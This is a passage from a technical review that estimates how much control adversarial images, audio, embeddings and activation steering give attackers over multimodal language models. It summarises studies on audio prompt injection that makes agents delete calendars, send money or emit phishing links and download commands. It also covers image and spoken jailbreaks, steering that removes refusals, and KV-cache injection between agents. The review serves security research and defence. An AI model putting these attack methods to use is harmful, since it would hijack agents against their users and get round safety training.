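Li and colleagues conclude that a region with few pixels can store only a few different responses. Larger regions of the same shape generally work better, but shape also matters. In all three models, 30-pixel corners beat the narrowest border despite having fewer pixels. A solid square can fill whole patches, while a thin border changes only the edge of each patch it touches, which may give the encoder less to respond to.

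There is also a limit on how well one perturbation can tell similar scenes apart. Let φ be the encoder, and let L be the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the attacker adds the same perturbation δ to pictures x₁ and x₂, then

‖φ(x₁ + δ) − φ(x₂ + δ)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The perturbation does not appear on the right-hand side, because adding it to both pictures leaves their difference unchanged. If two outputs require vectors a distance D apart, the original pictures must differ by at least D/L. Two almost identical video frames differ by less than that, so no perturbation added to both can produce the two outputs.

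Li and colleagues present their analysis as qualitative, and numbers are hard to derive from it. It assumes one fixed target vector for each output, but many vectors can produce the same text, so the necessary distance D may be small. In practice, the attack could separate fairly similar scenes, succeeding 62% of the time with five driving scenes from one continuous video and 72% with two robot scenes. The bound also doesn't limit how much text a single scene can trigger.

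### How much text a picture normally carries

A model that transcribes a page correctly has received all of the text through the image vectors, so ordinary reading offers a comparison for altered images. In *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) rendered passages of increasing length as images and asked DeepSeek-OCR to read them. They scored each transcript by its edit distance, the number of single-character corrections it needed.

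Accuracy fell in three phases as texts got longer. Transcripts of short texts were almost perfect. Beyond a certain length, texts of the same length could produce few errors or many. At still greater lengths, the transcripts were mostly wrong. In one comparison, the researchers used texts of under 5,000 characters to represent the first phase and texts of over 15,000 to represent the last. With 1,024-pixel input and 256 vectors, these limits correspond to about 20 and 59 characters per vector.

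In the erratic phase, the text was still recoverable. Moving the page by a few pixels, so that the patch boundaries fell in different places, reduced the errors in nearly every failed example to almost nothing. Moving the page did not help after the collapse. Zhuang and colleagues also pasted short and long texts onto canvases of equal size, with all the letters at the same scale, and the long texts still failed. They conclude that the vectors had run out of capacity. But the model also had to write at least three times as much for the long texts, so the test cannot separate a limit in the vectors from difficulty generating long output.

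The researchers summarise the results in a difficulty score,

Z = w₀ + a log D + α log G,

where G is the number of characters per vector, D is the number of text lines per patch height, and w₀ depends on the resolution. The probability of collapse is 1/(1 + e^(−Z)). The fit gave α = 5.53 and a = 2.91, so the amount of text per vector matters more than how tightly the lines are packed. From α, Zhuang and colleagues calculate that the erratic phase always covers a 2.2-fold range of text lengths. This treats D as fixed, but with an unchanged layout D grows with the square root of the text length, which reduces the range to about 1.9. With the same a and α, the model also fitted the pattern in InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

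Twenty characters are about four or five text tokens, whereas one free embedding of Llama-3.1-8B could encode 1,568 tokens of book text. Readable letters therefore use only a tiny part of a vector's capacity. Each vector may have carried even less information than four or five tokens would suggest. Zhuang and colleagues shuffled blocks of text to stop the language model from guessing, but the blocks were long passages of ordinary prose, such as a quarter of a chapter from *Pride and Prejudice*, so the model could still predict much of the text within each block.

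Even so, a legible page can determine far more output than the hidden perturbations have, roughly 1,100 tokens (5,000 characters) compared with 60 random words. An attacker with full control of a picture could write the target text on it and add an instruction to repeat it, as a text attacker can. A small perturbation budget rules this out because the text would be clearly visible.

### The measurement that is missing

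To measure the attack multiplier κ and the attack resistance χ for images, an experiment must vary both the target length and the number of free pixels. None of these studies varied both. *Attention Hijacking* lengthened the random target but kept the budget fixed, and *Semantic Router* enlarged the altered region but kept the targets at one word. The 60-word result only suggests that χ is at most a few thousand nominal bits per output bit, compared with about 14 for an embedding of Llama-3.1-8B.

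A direct measurement could follow Fort's design, with k colour values that the attack may change and m possible settings for each. Longer and longer targets of random tokens would again give t_max, the length at which half of the tokens are correct. For a vocabulary of V entries and a picture that fills N positions,

κ = t_max / N and χ = k log₂ m / (t_max log₂ V).

The experimenter would then repeat the procedure for different values of k. If t_max grows in proportion to k, pixels behave like embedding coordinates and χ is a constant. With a χ of 20, similar to that of embeddings in small models, a 336×336 picture at 8/255 could control about 4,400 tokens. If t_max grows only with the logarithm of k, as the number of controllable pictures seemed to do in Fort's classifiers, extra pixels soon add very little control.

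The results on borders and corners show that experiments should test the same number of pixels both as solid blocks and as scattered points. Bailey and colleagues' results show that the budget should vary separately from k, since a few large changes can succeed where many small ones fail. The searches should also run until more steps no longer help, and the final score should come from free generation.

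A second run on the same model would optimise the image vectors directly, without an encoder. If this produced much longer texts than the pixel attack, the encoder and the budget would be the main limits on the attacker. If both runs stopped at a similar length, the limit would be the language model or the search.

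## How much of the output can altered audio dictate?

Attackers could use altered audio to dictate whole sentences years before the current multimodal models appeared. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text model, with full access to its weights. They took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong transcriptions for each. In all 1,000 cases they found a faint noise that made DeepSpeech output the chosen text exactly. On average the noise peaked 31 decibels below the recording, at about 3% of its amplitude. The attack also worked on clips of classical music, with noise at about 10% of the music's amplitude.

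A short clip could produce a long text, at up to 50 characters per second. This limit applies to all audio, altered or not, because the DeepSpeech recogniser divides sound into 50 frames per second and assigns each frame a single letter, space or blank. It then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, which can only shorten the text.

Fifty characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, hold at most 50 × log₂ 27, or about 240 bits. One second of sound has 16,000 samples of 16 bits each, or 256,000 nominal bits. The ratio is therefore more than 1,000 input bits per output bit, compared with about 14 for an embedding of Llama-3.1-8B. But this ratio is not an attack resistance χ, which describes the point where an attacker cannot control any more output. Here the recogniser reached its maximum output first, and the attacker may have been able to control more. Recording at 48,000 samples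 per second would triple the ratio without making DeepSpeech any harder to attack.

The loudness of the added noise is a better measure of how hard it is to control the output. Each extra character in the target text required about 0.1 decibels more noise, so if that trend holds, 60 extra characters would double the noise's amplitude. At the full 50 characters per second, the noise averaged about 13% of the recording's amplitude. Longer recordings were easier to control, which seemed roughly to offset the extra noise that longer targets required.

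Later recognisers output text token by token, with no fixed limit per frame. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked one of these, Google's Lingvo, and made it output all 1,000 target sentences exactly. Listeners reported background noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the originals. However, each target was about as long as the sentence it replaced, because the researchers thought it unrealistic to turn a ten-word clip into twenty words. The result therefore doesn't show how much more text the altered audio could have dictated.

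### Short sounds with simple effects

Raina and colleagues built a 0.64-second sound that, when played before someone's speech, makes the Whisper recogniser output its end-of-text marker first, so the transcript is empty. They built one for each of eight Whisper models, and each sound worked on more than 97% of new recordings. That rate measures how reliably the attack works on different speech, not how much output it can specify. The sound has 10,240 samples, or about 106,000 nominal bits under the amplitude limit, and the attack uses them to force a single token.

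Most of the failures came from long recordings. For one of the largest models tested, the recordings on which the attack failed had transcripts averaging 43 words without it, compared with 17 for the rest. The attack still shortened those transcripts to an average of 25 words. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a two-second sound played before the speech. On audiobook recordings, the sound added at least ten percentage points to the word error rate in 91% of medium-length clips but only 75% of long ones. On a second collection, which the recogniser already transcribed poorly, it succeeded at least 95% of the time at every length.

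*Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes altered audio that makes speech models keep generating until they reach their length limit. The attacker makes the output long but doesn't choose its content, so specifying the attacker's choice may take very few bits.

### Exact sentences from audio language models

Audio language models pass encoded sound to a language model, which can answer questions about it or follow spoken instructions. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested whether noise could make one such model, Qwen2-Audio, output an exact phrase. The three target phrases were "Hey Qwen" alone, "Hey Qwen" with an order to delete the user's calendar events, and "Hey Qwen" with an order to send someone money. For each target, they optimised noise lasting two or four seconds, with a maximum amplitude of 1% or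 10% of full scale. The model produced the exact target every time, in all 12 combinations and with ten random seeds for each.

Every attempt in this test succeeded, so the test doesn't show the limit on how much output altered audio can dictate. The longest target is only six words, while even two seconds of the quieter noise has about 299,000 nominal bits. The conditions were also easy, because the noise was the model's entire input, with no speech or written prompt that could also influence the output.

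Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Their attacker alters a recording without knowing what someone else will ask the model about it. The alterations imitate the natural echo of a room. Each 0.2 seconds of sound has its own 0.2-second filter, so the attacker still adjusts about as many numbers as there are samples. The researchers optimised each 15-second recording over 100 user instructions and tested it with 100 others, on 13 models.

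The target texts included refusals, false claims of up to ten words and messages with a malicious link. On average, the exact text appeared in the reply 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the kind of target. The attack also made three models that could use tools write a complete command to download a file, about 25 tokens long, in 85% to 100% of trials. Much of that command follows a fixed format described in the model's instructions, so forcing it takes far fewer bits than forcing 25 random tokens.

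None of these audio studies used random words as targets, so there is still no good estimate of χ for audio, and no figure to compare with the 60 random words that an altered image made a model output.

### How success depends on the amount of audio

Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the altered recording, using Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI. With 7.5 seconds of audio, the exact target appeared at least 71% of the time, and the model showed the intended behaviour at least 63% of the time. With 10 seconds, these figures rose to at least 87% and 75%. At 16,000 samples per second, the longer recording gave the attacker 160,000 values to adjust instead of 120,000. Shortening the recording reduced success most for phishing links and tool commands, which have to be correct in every character.

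This is direct evidence that extra degrees of freedom help, but a longer recording also fills more of the model's input and may draw more of its attention. Another experiment in the paper kept the degrees of freedom constant, altering 15 seconds of a longer recording to make Gemma-3n, a small Google model, report that it could not hear anything. The model produced the exact text every time for recordings of one and three minutes, 95% of the time at five minutes and 66% at ten. At ten minutes, it showed the intended behaviour 58% of the time. Altering 30 seconds instead of 15 raised this to 89%, although 30 seconds was still only 5% of the recording.

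The amount of sound an attacker needs depends on the target and on what else is in the input. Sadasivan and colleagues needed only two seconds when the input contained nothing else. Chen and colleagues put the practical minimum at about ten seconds when the attacker doesn't know the user's question.

SpeechGPT was much harder to attack than the other 12 models. It converts sound into a sequence of tokens from a list of only 1,000, and the exact target appeared in 23% to 57% of its replies. Two other models that use audio tokens have lists of more than 16,300, and the attack worked well on both. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to SpeechGPT's smaller list. But a token from a list of 1,000 nominally holds about 10 bits, compared with 14 for a list of 16,300, which seems too small a difference to explain the drop in success. A more likely reason is that coarser tokens make the search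 harder, because a faint change to the sound often leaves the token unchanged.

A larger perturbation budget does not always help either. *SoundBreak* (2026) tested attacks on VideoLLaMA2, which takes both video and sound, and ran each attack until it converged. Success sometimes fell as the budget grew. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the search must have missed attacks that were at least as successful.

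### Altering only part of the sound

An attacker may not need to adjust the whole recording. In *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that make models comply with harmful spoken requests. Qwen3-Omni's encoder turns each request into a sequence of about 60 vectors on average, each corresponding to a short stretch of sound. The researchers found that about ten of the 60 stretches, or 16%, held 90% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values).

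A later version of the attack altered only the stretches of audio with the most gradient energy at each step. A separate model judged whether the replies complied with the request.

| Share of stretches altered at each step | Success on Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|
| 100% | 87% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 38% |

When the search was limited to a quarter of the stretches, it took 323 steps on average instead of 257. The linear theory for classifiers predicts a small loss like this. Dimensions that contain 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length) retain about 95% of its length, so under an ℓ2 budget the attacker needs only about 5% more perturbation. A random sixth of the dimensions would require about 2.4 times as much.

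The attack chose which quarter of the stretches to alter again at every step, so over hundreds of steps it could alter far more than a quarter of the recording. Fang and colleagues also ran the ordinary attack to the end and then erased its changes outside the quarter of stretches with the most gradient energy. Success fell to 1%, compared with 0% for unaltered requests. The experiment therefore shows that few directions are useful at any one step, but it doesn't show that the finished perturbation needs few dimensions. Fixing the permitted stretches before the search begins would test whether it does. The target was also a short opening phrase followed by any compliant answer, and a long exact text might need more of the recording.

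### Attacking through the encoder alone

Many audio language models combine a public encoder, such as Whisper's, with a language model whose weights may be secret. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, showed that access to the encoder can be enough for an attack. They generated a spoken command with a speech synthesiser and saved the vectors that the encoder produced for it. Then, without using the language model, they searched for a single noise that, when added to any recording, would move the encoder's vectors towards the saved ones. The attacker changes only the waveform, although Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, describe this as tampering with the model's internal vectors.

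The noise had a maximum amplitude of 2% of full scale. On average across three collections of new recordings, Qwen2-Audio's output matched "Unlock the door" 92.6% of the time, "I will delete your data" 91.5%, and "Hey Qwen" 72.8%, even when alternative spellings of "Hey Qwen" counted as correct. On one-second clips, "Hey Qwen" fell to 61%, but the longer "I will delete your data" still worked 93.6% of the time, so clip length cannot be the only difficulty.

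As with the attack that matched one picture's vectors to another's, the target is something the encoder can certainly produce, so the attacker can only aim for what the model would do if given some real recording. The method runs 3.7 times as fast as a search through the whole model and uses half the memory.

### What playback and compression remove

Attacks are much less effective when the sound does not reach the model as an exact digital copy. When Qin and colleagues simulated playing their recordings in rooms of various shapes, the success rate fell from 100% to zero. Optimising over many simulated rooms raised it to between 63% and 65%, but every listener could then hear noise. A version designed to be both robust and quiet succeeded half the time, and listeners still noticed noise in 83% of cases.

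Sadasivan and colleagues played the attacks from a laptop speaker to a phone. Every attack optimised without preparation for playback failed. Shifting the noise in time and masking random frequency bands during optimisation raised success to 70%, and also adding random noise raised it to 100%. They then processed the original file of the successful "Hey Qwen" attack and the phone's recording of it in several ways.

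| Processing | Original file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate changed by 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec compression, 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec compression, 12 kilobits per second or less | 0% | 0% |

Playback seems to leave the attack with so little margin that processing too weak to stop it in the original file stops it in the phone recording. More searching can restore some of that margin. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) also used a real speaker and microphone, and counted only perfect transcriptions. Its attack unexpectedly became more effective when more weight was put on making it hard to hear, possibly because the search then took many more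 steps.

Compression limits the usable bits because a codec, the software that compresses and restores the sound, cannot pass on more information than its bit rate. At 16 kilobits per second, a low setting for the Opus codec used in internet calls, at most 16,000 of the 256,000 nominal bits per second get through. That is enough to specify about 1,000 text tokens per second. Even EnCodec's lowest setting in the table's tests, 1.5 kilobits per second, allows nearly 100 tokens per second. So compression stopped these attacks because they relied on details of the sound that the codec discards, not because it left too few bits for a short command.

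Roh and colleagues confirmed this by placing the attack in the parts of a recording that a codec preserves. They altered EnCodec's internal representation of the recording, converted the result back into sound, and compressed it with Opus at varying bit rates during the search. At moderate bit rates, the target text appeared in 85.5% of replies on average, while an attack on the waveform prepared the same way never exceeded 26%. About 88% of the successful perturbation's energy lay below 4,000 hertz, where codecs allocate most of their bits. A signal confined to that range needs only 8,000 samples per second, half as many as the full waveform has. The attack also survived MP3 compression, which was not used during the search.

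### Sound as a way to deliver words

An attacker can also simply speak to the model, using the audio channel as a slow form of text. Ordinary speech, at about 150 words per minute, carries roughly three tokens, or about 50 nominal bits, per second. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a speech synthesiser to read aloud stories containing harmful requests in five styles, including authoritative, warm and urgent. They needed no access to the models' weights.

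Reading the stories aloud raised their success rate on GPT-4o Realtime from 44% to 58% on one set of requests and from 40% to 67% on another. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate on the first set rose only from 86% to 89%. These figures overstate the effect of the voice because they compare one written version with the best of five spoken ones. Another version of the attack, which also rewrote the wording over 30 rounds, reached 98% on Gemini, compared with 90% when it used a standard voice.

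Choosing among five styles adds only about 2.3 bits to the attacker's options, and most of the success comes from the words. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the stories worked 99% of the time as text and 85% when spoken.

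## How little input does it take to change behaviour rather than dictate words?

A spoken story that gets a model to comply with a request leaves the wording of the reply to the model. Dictating random words takes the most input of any goal, because the model can't predict any of the output and the attacker has to supply every bit. An attacker who wants one harmful action, such as a call to a particular tool, only has to overcome the surprisal of that action, and the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about language and the tool's format.

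### The surprisal cost of a behaviour

Let A be the set of all outputs that carry out the action, and P(y) the probability that the model gives output y when nobody interferes. The surprisal of the action is

h = −log₂ Σ P(y), summed over every y in A.

If the attacker needs χ nominal input bits for each output bit, forcing the action takes about χh nominal bits.

Suppose a model would take the action about once in a trillion attempts, a surprisal of 40 bits. The table compares this action with 40 random tokens, using the resistances Fort measured in Pythia-70M.

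| Goal | Surprisal | Text, χ = 8.3 | Embedding, χ = 21.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action, in any wording | 40 bits | about 330 bits, or 21 tokens | about 870 bits, or 54 coordinates |
| 40 random tokens | 625 bits | about 5,190 bits, or 332 tokens | about 13,560 bits, or 848 coordinates |

The 54 coordinates are about a tenth of one embedding in this model. An attacker who can try many times needs even less input if the model samples its output at random instead of always choosing the most probable token. To succeed about once in a thousand attempts, the attacker needs to supply only 30 of the 40 bits, which takes about 16 tokens.

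These figures rest on the assumption that resistance measured on random tokens in a 70-million-parameter model also holds for meaningful actions in much larger models. The best support comes from Kuratov and colleagues, who found that a single vector has a roughly fixed capacity in bits, which in the Llama models was about the same for books and random words. At Llama-3.1-8B's resistance of about 14, the 40-bit action would take 36 of its 4,096 coordinates. In three Pythia models, however, the vector removed 21% to 32% less surprisal from books than from random words, so each bit of natural text required up to one and a half times as much input.

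All of these experiments used embeddings to dictate exact texts, so they did not test text prompts or actions that can be worded in many ways. For text prompts, some evidence suggests that the amount of input needed per bit is not fixed. Among the random tokens that Bhargava and colleagues managed to force, the less probable ones did not need longer prompts. The 21-token figure is therefore only a rough guide.

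Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured behaviours directly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, using a thousand statements for each of five personality traits and outlooks that the model normally disowns. Before each question they placed up to 128 example answers in character. They also pushed the model's activations towards the trait with varying strength. The model's answers closely followed the formula

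log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α).

The odds are the probability of an answer in character divided by the probability of the other answer, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the push. The other letters are constants fitted for each trait. On settings that Bigelow and colleagues left out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98.

For a rare behaviour, the log-odds in base 2 are almost exactly the negative of its surprisal, so the formula matches the surprisal account. The behaviour starts with a deficit b, which the examples and the push each reduce. Once the three terms sum to more than zero, the behaviour is more likely than not. Close to that point, a few more examples can make an unusual behaviour the usual one.

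The formula does not support a constant χ, though. Because α is above zero, each further example adds less than the one before, so overcoming twice the deficit takes more than twice as many examples. Tokens chosen by a search may not have these diminishing returns, since they need not repeat the same information. The behaviour here was also a one-word answer with an initial probability far above one in a trillion.

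### Steering with one direction

Pushing activations in this way is called activation steering. The usual method starts with two sets of texts, D₊, which shows a behaviour, and D₋, which does not. The experimenter runs the model on both, records the activation r at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts the averages:

v = (average of r over D₊) − (average of r over D₋).

While the model is generating, a program replaces each activation r at that layer with r + λv. A positive λ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. With a suitable v, adjusting λ alone can change a reply's language or tone, or whether a chat model refuses requests.

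λ is a 16-bit number, so it has about as many nominal bits as one text token. Changing it can alter the character of every reply the model gives, but for a given prompt it can produce at most 65,536 different outputs, too few to dictate even two random tokens.

Calling this an attack with one degree of freedom is misleading because it counts only the number the attacker sets last. The attacker also needs v, which in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, or 65,536 nominal bits. Finding good values for them took example texts and access to the model's activations, and the attacker needs that access again to add v during generation. The count of 256 numbers in Tarasov and colleagues' restricted search was misleading for the same reason.

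Finding v also involves several choices. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors made from prompts alone, from prompts with answers, and from answers alone, with activations either taken from the last token or averaged over the whole text. The attacker must also choose a layer, and Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically worked in only one or a few. It had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. Even in the right layer, the log-odds rose in proportion to λ only over a limited range, so an attacker can't overcome arbitrarily high surprisal just by increasing λ.

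Although steering requires far more access than prompting, it often works less well. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that prompting can offer a better balance between control and the quality of the text. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for the reason by running the same reply with and without an instruction and subtracting the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to flatter the user changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. They then calculated a separate strength for each token from its activation,

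λ(r) = max(0, w·r + c),

where the vector w and the number c are fitted to imitate the effect of a prompt. This worked better than constant steering on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on two of them. But w is as long as v, so the improvement doubles the number of coordinates that the experimenter has to find.

### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly

Can a prompt have the same effect as successful steering? Mishra and colleagues proved that almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations. Their theorem builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different activations, a property called injectivity.

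There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they produce at a given layer and position have a total volume of zero, and a vector chosen at random would miss them all. But a real steering vector is computed from the model's own activations, so the proof also has to rule out the possibility that the weights happen to make r + v equal one of the activations a prompt can produce. It does this by treating the weights θ as the random quantity.

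1. A real-analytic function is one that equals its Taylor series near every point. Attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU are all real-analytic in the weights, and so is a whole transformer built from them.
2. Unless a real-analytic function is zero everywhere, the points where it is zero have total volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues apply this to h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², which is zero when the prompts s and s′ lead to the same activation. For any two prompts, they construct one set of weights that keeps the activations apart. This shows that h is not zero everywhere, so random initial weights make the prompts collide with probability zero.
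3. Training cannot undo this. A step of gradient descent is itself a real-analytic map, and it almost never squeezes a region with positive volume into a set with none. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.
4. Mishra and colleagues replace one of the two activations in h with a steered one. The vector v is a difference between averages of activations, so it is real-analytic in the weights too. They again construct weights that keep the two activations apart, assuming that the texts in D₊ and D₋ vary in length and wording. Adding up zero probabilities over all prompts still gives zero.

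The proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. It does not cover the rounding that computers do, which makes exact collisions possible. Nikolaou and colleagues also note that someone could build a model with collisions on purpose, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. But they found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. Mishra and colleagues found no match for steered activations in a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

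### The same behaviour from different activations

A text attacker only has to produce the same behaviour, not the same activations, and several of Mishra and colleagues' own experiments show that a prompt can do this.

The experiments used three chat models with up to about a billion parameters, two steering vectors and ten prompts for each vector. One search tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for a matching activation. It recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time when the activations were steered. The closest tokens were mostly those of the original prompt, which led to an unsteered reply. However, this search only considers prompts of the same length as the original.

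To test longer prompts, the researchers placed between 1 and 64 worked examples before the request. With 32 or more, Llama-3.2-1B began to show the same behaviour as under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The researchers also showed the model a steered reply and told it to copy the text. It did so word for word, but its activations still did not match those under steering. Although copying gives an attacker nothing new, it shows that identical outputs can come from different activations.

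Adding one word was almost as effective as steering at preventing refusals. On 572 requests that a safe model should refuse, the share of replies without a refusal started between 4% and 56% across six models. One added word raised it to between 77% and 99.7%, and steering raised it to between 98% and 100%. The scoring only looked for stock phrases of refusal, so it counted some useless replies as successes. Even so, one word had a large effect, although a resistance of 8.3 would let one token supply only about two bits. This suggests that changing this behaviour takes less input than a resistance measured on random tokens implies.

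A seventh model supports the researchers' warning that successful steering doesn't show that a prompt attack would work. Its developers had trained it to withstand changes to its activations, yet steering still worked 91% of the time. The one-word attack never worked on it, though a better text attack might.

The failed searches are weak evidence too. Mishra and colleagues also tried placing up to 15 freely chosen vectors before the prompt, which their theorem does not cover, and could not reproduce the steered replies. But Kuratov and colleagues had made a Llama model of the same size reproduce 512 tokens from a single vector. Mishra and colleagues' search therefore probably missed vectors that would have worked, and the searches for text may have missed working prompts too.

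Mishra and colleagues leave near matches, meaning text that only approximates steered activations, for future work. These matter most to an attacker, who only needs a prompt close enough to give the same output. Akar (2026) searched for such text in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the text reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and it also worked with new prompts and on other models. For another behaviour, the search succeeded only partly. German is an easy case because a plain instruction to answer in German would do the same, so the result does not show that every steered behaviour has a near match in text.

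### Does steering recreate states the model naturally uses?

If steering put a model into roughly the same state as a suitable prompt does, its success would be good evidence that such a prompt exists. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this on two tasks, turning verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English words into Spanish with a Llama model. The normal prompts contained correctly paired examples of the task, while the shuffled prompts contained the same words in the wrong pairs.

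The researchers then tried to restore the right answer to the shuffled prompts by changing the activation at the last token. As a reference, they copied in the normal prompt's activations at a chosen layer and every later one, which produced the right answer for all 64 test prompts in each model. This raised the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative answer, and the table shows what share of that gain each smaller change achieved.

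| Change at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from the normal prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore did not work by recreating the natural activation at that layer. The test covered one layer and one position in each model, and the researchers had picked tasks on which steering worked well. The comparison gives stronger evidence than the theorem does that steered states are unlike natural ones, because it measures how large the difference is. Yet in both tasks, a prompt with the correct pairs has the same effect as steering.

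The task's own vector did not always point in the most effective direction. In Llama, it had a far larger effect than any of four other vectors of the same length. But in Qwen, three vectors derived from the same task or another one achieved 61% to 67% of the reference gain, more than the task's own vector, and a random one achieved 17.5%.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows how pushing activations in a straight line can take them away from their natural states. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages lay around a loop, in the order of the week. When the researchers moved the activation in a straight line from one day to another, it cut across the inside of the loop, and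 the model's answer jumped between days that are not neighbours. On some tasks, near the middle of the line, unrelated words became more probable than any sensible answer. Moving along the loop instead took the model through the days in order. However, the researchers had to fit this curve to the averages in 64 dimensions, so it takes more information to specify than one direction and one strength.

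Changing very few dimensions can still redirect a computation naturally if the model stores the relevant information compactly. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. When they flipped this bit in the activations but left the written text unchanged, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random changes in the same number of dimensions did this about 2% of the time. One or two directions out of 3,584 were enough for the full effect, because the model had already learned the rule for computing the next state. But the researchers had trained this model to write out its states, and other models may not store information in a form that is so easy to edit.

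## Do attackers of deployed multimodal agents get these degrees of freedom?

To add a steering vector to a model's activations, an attacker needs access to the computer that runs the model, which someone who edits a web page doesn't have. But deployed agents read pages, e-mails, screenshots and recordings made by strangers, and can click, buy or run commands in response. A stranger's control over an agent depends on which of these channels the stranger can write to, and on how well the stranger can search for effective inputs without the model's gradients.

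### What an outsider can write to

Text is the easiest channel to reach. Anyone can post a review, send an e-mail or publish a page, and an agent that reads it puts the words into the model's input. Agents also call tools, programs such as a calendar or a search engine, whose output often contains text that strangers wrote. Whoever publishes a tool also writes its description, which the model reads before deciding whether to use it. An attacker can choose every token they write in either place.

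Agents that work from screenshots also receive the pictures other people put on a page. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls a single product photo or profile picture, while the website determines where it appears and what surrounds it. Users who upload a picture to get past a model's safety training have more freedom because they control every pixel. They also don't need to hide their changes, so no perturbation budget applies.

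A caller to a voice agent controls the sound, but the connection compresses it, and compression made many faint perturbations fail in earlier tests. An attacker who can upload a recording avoids the connection's compression.

Chat services normally accept text, images and audio from the public, but not vectors. Many agents search a database of stored vectors to find relevant documents, but these vectors usually only select a document, and the model then reads its text. An attacker who plants a vector in the database can influence which text the model reads, but cannot set the model's input embeddings.

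Some systems do pass vectors between their components. Each attention layer in a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token, in what is called the KV cache. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) cites DistServe and Mooncake, two designs for running models at scale, as evidence that systems now store, move and reuse these caches across machines. In some research systems, agents send each other internal states instead of written messages. *LCGuard* (2026) cites Cache-to-Cache, which converts one model's cache into a form that another model can use.

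*KVMARK* (2026) describes an attack on this route in LatentMAS, a research framework for such agents. The attacker computes the equivalent of a steering vector from caches saved with and without a malicious text, then adds it to a new, clean cache to reproduce the text's effect without including the text. In a variant that computed the vector with a different statistical method, changing only the keys lowered the system's accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and changing both keys and values lowered it by about 40. If agents send a short written message alongside the cache, the attacker can leave the message unchanged, so checking the message doesn't reveal the attack.

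To do this, an attacker must control one of the agents or be able to alter the cache in transit between them. The experiments show that the vector channel is dangerous once someone can write to it, but they don't show that an outsider has gained access to it in a product.

### Why white-box attacks weaken without gradients

Black-box attackers often optimise an input on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target model. In the linear classifier, if θ is the angle between the surrogate's weights and the target's, an ℓ2 perturbation built on the surrogate must be 1/cos θ times as large as one built on the target to have the same effect. If the two sets of weights are unrelated, this factor is typically about 388 for an image with 150,528 pixel values, the same as for a random perturbation. Transfer therefore requires the two models to respond to similar patterns.

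Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for such similarities in more than 40 open models. They optimised images to make a model give useful answers to harmful requests, then showed each image to other models. Every image worked on the model it was made for within fewer than 500 optimisation steps. Almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight and on none outside the group.

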